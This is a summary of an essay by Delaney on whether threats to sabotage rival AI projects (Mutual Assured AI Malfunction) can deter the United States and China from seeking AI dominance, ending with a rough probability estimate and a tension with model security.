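A great power might also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats already deter the leading states from bidding for AI dominance. A bid would endanger rivals whether the state succeeded or lost control of its own system, so they have reason to stop the project first. If every state knows this, none will dare to try. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and recommends that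 governments preserve it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction from the recommendation. The essay collects arguments from the paper, its critics and a later response by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, and adds some new ones. Delaney mostly considers a case in which the United States leads and China makes the threat.

Deterrence works only if China can recognise a bid for dominance. There may be no obvious moment when one begins, because the United States could expand its data centres and training runs a little at a time. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Defenders of deterrence can reply that American companies' security is probably too weak to keep their progress secret, and that a threat need not have an exact trigger. Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what would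 make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but a vague trigger also makes mistakes more likely.

China must also be able to stop the project. The United States might protect its data centres or spread training across many sites, and researchers would keep what they had learned even after a successful attack. The counterargument is that AI computing is concentrated in a few places today and relatively easy to disrupt, and that protecting it would take money and time, during which China might catch up. This is probably right for now, but the prospect of attack gives the United States a reason to spread out its computing, which would weaken the threat.

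American leaders would then have to believe that China would attack. They might doubt it because an attack on American soil could lead to nuclear war, and Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. China might also feel less need to attack if it expected to copy American advances quickly, or trusted its nuclear weapons to protect it even from a country with superintelligence. Delaney replies that China could begin with small steps and show it was serious as it went. Strategic ideas can also change quickly. For example, mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

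Finally, the two sides would have to keep the conflict limited. The same computing infrastructure supports the civilian economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on it as the start of a larger war. American leaders might also fear that backing down would look weak, even if it were sensible. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Delaney adds that China might make it easier for the United States to stop by agreeing to slow its own AI work in return. A negotiated slowdown seems the most plausible peaceful outcome, but it would need verification that the two countries have not yet managed to arrange.

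Delaney puts numbers on a three-step version of the argument:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. Raising each by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten points gives 15%. The estimates are personal judgements, but sabotage would be unreliable even at 39%.

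Preserving the threat would also conflict with protecting AI models from theft. Delaney notes that people who favour this form of deterrence might not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into the projects and interfere with them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists, which requires strong protection against theft. A company would struggle to keep everyone else out while leaving its systems open to Chinese intelligence.
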